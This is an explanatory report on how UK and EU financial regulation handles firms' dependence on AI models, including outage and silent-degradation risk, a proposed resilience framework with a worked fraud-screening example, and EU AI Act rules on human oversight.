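The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, assessed AI in April 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial stability in focus AI in the financial system* (2025), it considered AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in markets, the operational risks of relying on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The committee identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. Linklaters' *Bank of England considers financial stability implications of AI* notes that such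 risks may require new measures even where existing rules can manage the risks to each firm.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted faster action. The Bank rejected the committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach, Reuters reported. In January 2026 the committee also recommended that HM Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. The Treasury designated cloud providers in July. The committee welcomed this but said the government might need to add AI firms later.

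The rules for designated suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They applied to no suppliers for the first 18 months, which supports the complaint about speed. However, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, so the delay is weak evidence against the Bank.

In May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. They warned that the most capable models could already outdo a skilled human at cyber tasks, and told firms to improve how they manage vulnerabilities, oversee suppliers and recover from attacks. The statement contained no new rules, and it mainly concerned attackers who use AI rather than the loss of a model that a firm uses.

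### Why a limit on downtime misses silent degradation

A service may be unable to continue without its model, even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented. Shelby thinks firms overlook this partly because the team that checks the model and the team that plans for outages rarely keep a shared register. He doesn't measure how common the problem is.

The resilience rules also have a gap. Firms usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time, which doesn't capture silent degradation, where a system keeps running but its output gets worse. In Shelby's example, a lender uses a model to score loan applications and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores for the new customers become less and less accurate. The lender stays within its limit on downtime because the model never stops running.

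Undetected bad decisions can easily do more harm than an outage. Suppose the lender tolerates four hours of downtime, and the number of sound decisions falls to 95% of normal for 90 days before unpaid loans reveal the problem. The resilience loss is 5 percentage points for 2,160 hours, or 10,800 percent-hours. A complete four-hour outage would cause a loss of 400. Unpaid loans also reveal only the bad approvals, since the lender never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

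A supplier can cause the same trouble by changing a model that its customers use over the internet. Shelby acknowledges that firms find this harder to detect than a fault in a model they run themselves.

### Shelby's proposals

Shelby proposes a five-step framework for firms to extend their existing resilience work to AI instead of setting up a separate process.

1. List every AI component that each important service uses, including those inside products the firm has bought.
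2. Sort the components by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them.
3. Set a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for downtime, and decide in advance when a model counts as failed.
4. Keep a fallback with enough staff who can still do the work, and exercise it.
5. Add up everything that depends on each supplier, since a supplier can be critical to the firm even if none of its individual uses is.

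The second step produces four tiers. Tier 1 contains irreducible critical components, which nothing could replace. Boards should know about these, and engineers should try to make them replaceable. Tier 2 contains critical components with a fallback or substitute, and the firm should rehearse switching to it. Tier 3 contains less critical components with no fallback, which could become critical if staff find more uses for them. Tier 4 contains less critical components that the firm can replace, and these need only ordinary monitoring.

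The framework is untested. Shelby applies it only to three invented cases and presents the tiers as a matter of judgement, with no measured thresholds.

### The method applied to an invented bank

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments an hour, day and night, and an outside supplier's model screens them for fraud. The model holds 100 payments an hour for a person to check. The bank has 20 analysts on duty who each check five an hour, so they just keep up.

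Payments are an important service and every payment needs screening, so the screening model is critical. The bank decides that no customer should wait more than four hours for a held payment, then considers two substitutes for the model. One is a second supplier's model, which could take over if it doesn't share a data centre with the first. Claude and Grok may have shared one in the outages of September 2026. The other is the bank's old set of fraud rules, which runs on its own computers but is cruder and holds 400 payments an hour.

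If the bank falls back on the rules with only its 20 analysts, the backlog grows by 300 payments an hour. After 80 minutes, 400 payments are waiting, and the next one will wait four hours. If 40 trained colleagues join the analysts immediately, all 60 can check 300 payments an hour, and the bank stays within its limit for 12 hours.

That might be enough for an outage like Google's, but not for one like Microsoft's. To get through 24 hours, the bank would need about 70 people on duty at all times, or roughly 210 working eight-hour shifts. It could instead relax the rules to hold fewer payments, but more fraud would get through. The model is therefore degradable in a short outage, because a cruder process can take over, and close to irreducible in a long one. Shelby's classes don't distinguish between short and long outages.

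The bank rehearses by switching to the rules for one afternoon every three months, while the model keeps running in the background to catch any fraud the rules miss. In the first rehearsal, staff are out of practice and check only 3.5 payments an hour each, which the bank could not have learned from its written plan. At that speed, 60 people would keep the bank within its limit for less than four and a half hours, not 12.

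The bank also needs a trigger for switching to the rules when the model gets worse without visibly failing. Each day it gives the model 50 made-up fraudulent payments, of which the model normally misses 5%, or two or three. If the model misses eight or more, a named manager makes the switch. Chance alone would cause this about once a year. If the model began to miss 20% of the payments, the trigger would work on the first day about four times in five. But if it began to miss 8%, the bank would need 23 days on average to notice. The test also can't show whether the model misses new kinds of fraud that nobody thought to include.

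### Objections to the rules

The most obvious objection is cost. The bank has to train people for work they rarely do, release them from their usual jobs to practise, and keep its old fraud rules up to date, which uses up part of the money the model saves. A bank that did this voluntarily might lose business to a cheaper rival that didn't, which is an argument for legally requiring both to do it.

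A firm can also comply on paper without being ready to lose a supplier. It sets its own tolerances and may choose generous ones, and its register can list a fallback team that has since lost most of its members. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional". Supervisors could ask how many payments the firm's staff cleared in the last rehearsal, because that number is harder to fake than a plan.

Some services have few real substitutes. Form3, a payments company that Britain designated in November, says it runs its service on several clouds so that payments continue if one fails. This is harder with AI models, because two models can give different answers to the same question. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a firm's systems and the model so that the firm can change suppliers. This layer makes it easier to connect a new model, but a bank still has to check whether that model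 detects fraud as well as the old one.

The hardest problem is that firms can't see their shared exposure. If 30 banks each choose the same backup supplier, every plan looks sound on its own, but the supplier may not have enough capacity if they all switch at once. The authorities are better placed to notice this, and they can use DORA's registers to count contracts, but they could still miss a model hidden inside another company's product. According to Shelby, how to combine firms' own assessments into a picture of the whole sector is an open problem.

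### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses a different aspect of dependence, human oversight of systems in use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

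Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. The testers in Anthropic's coding study approved about 86% of the plainly dangerous commands they saw, and there is little reason to think a warning would have prevented most of those approvals. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It also doesn't require overseers to be able to do the work without the system, which is what matters in an outage.

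The requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection. From December 2027, Article 14 should therefore cover a credit model like the one in Shelby's example if a lender uses it in the EU. It won't cover the invented bank's fraud model, even though a failure of that model could delay thousands of payments. For the fraud model, the bank has to rely on the resilience rules, which already apply.
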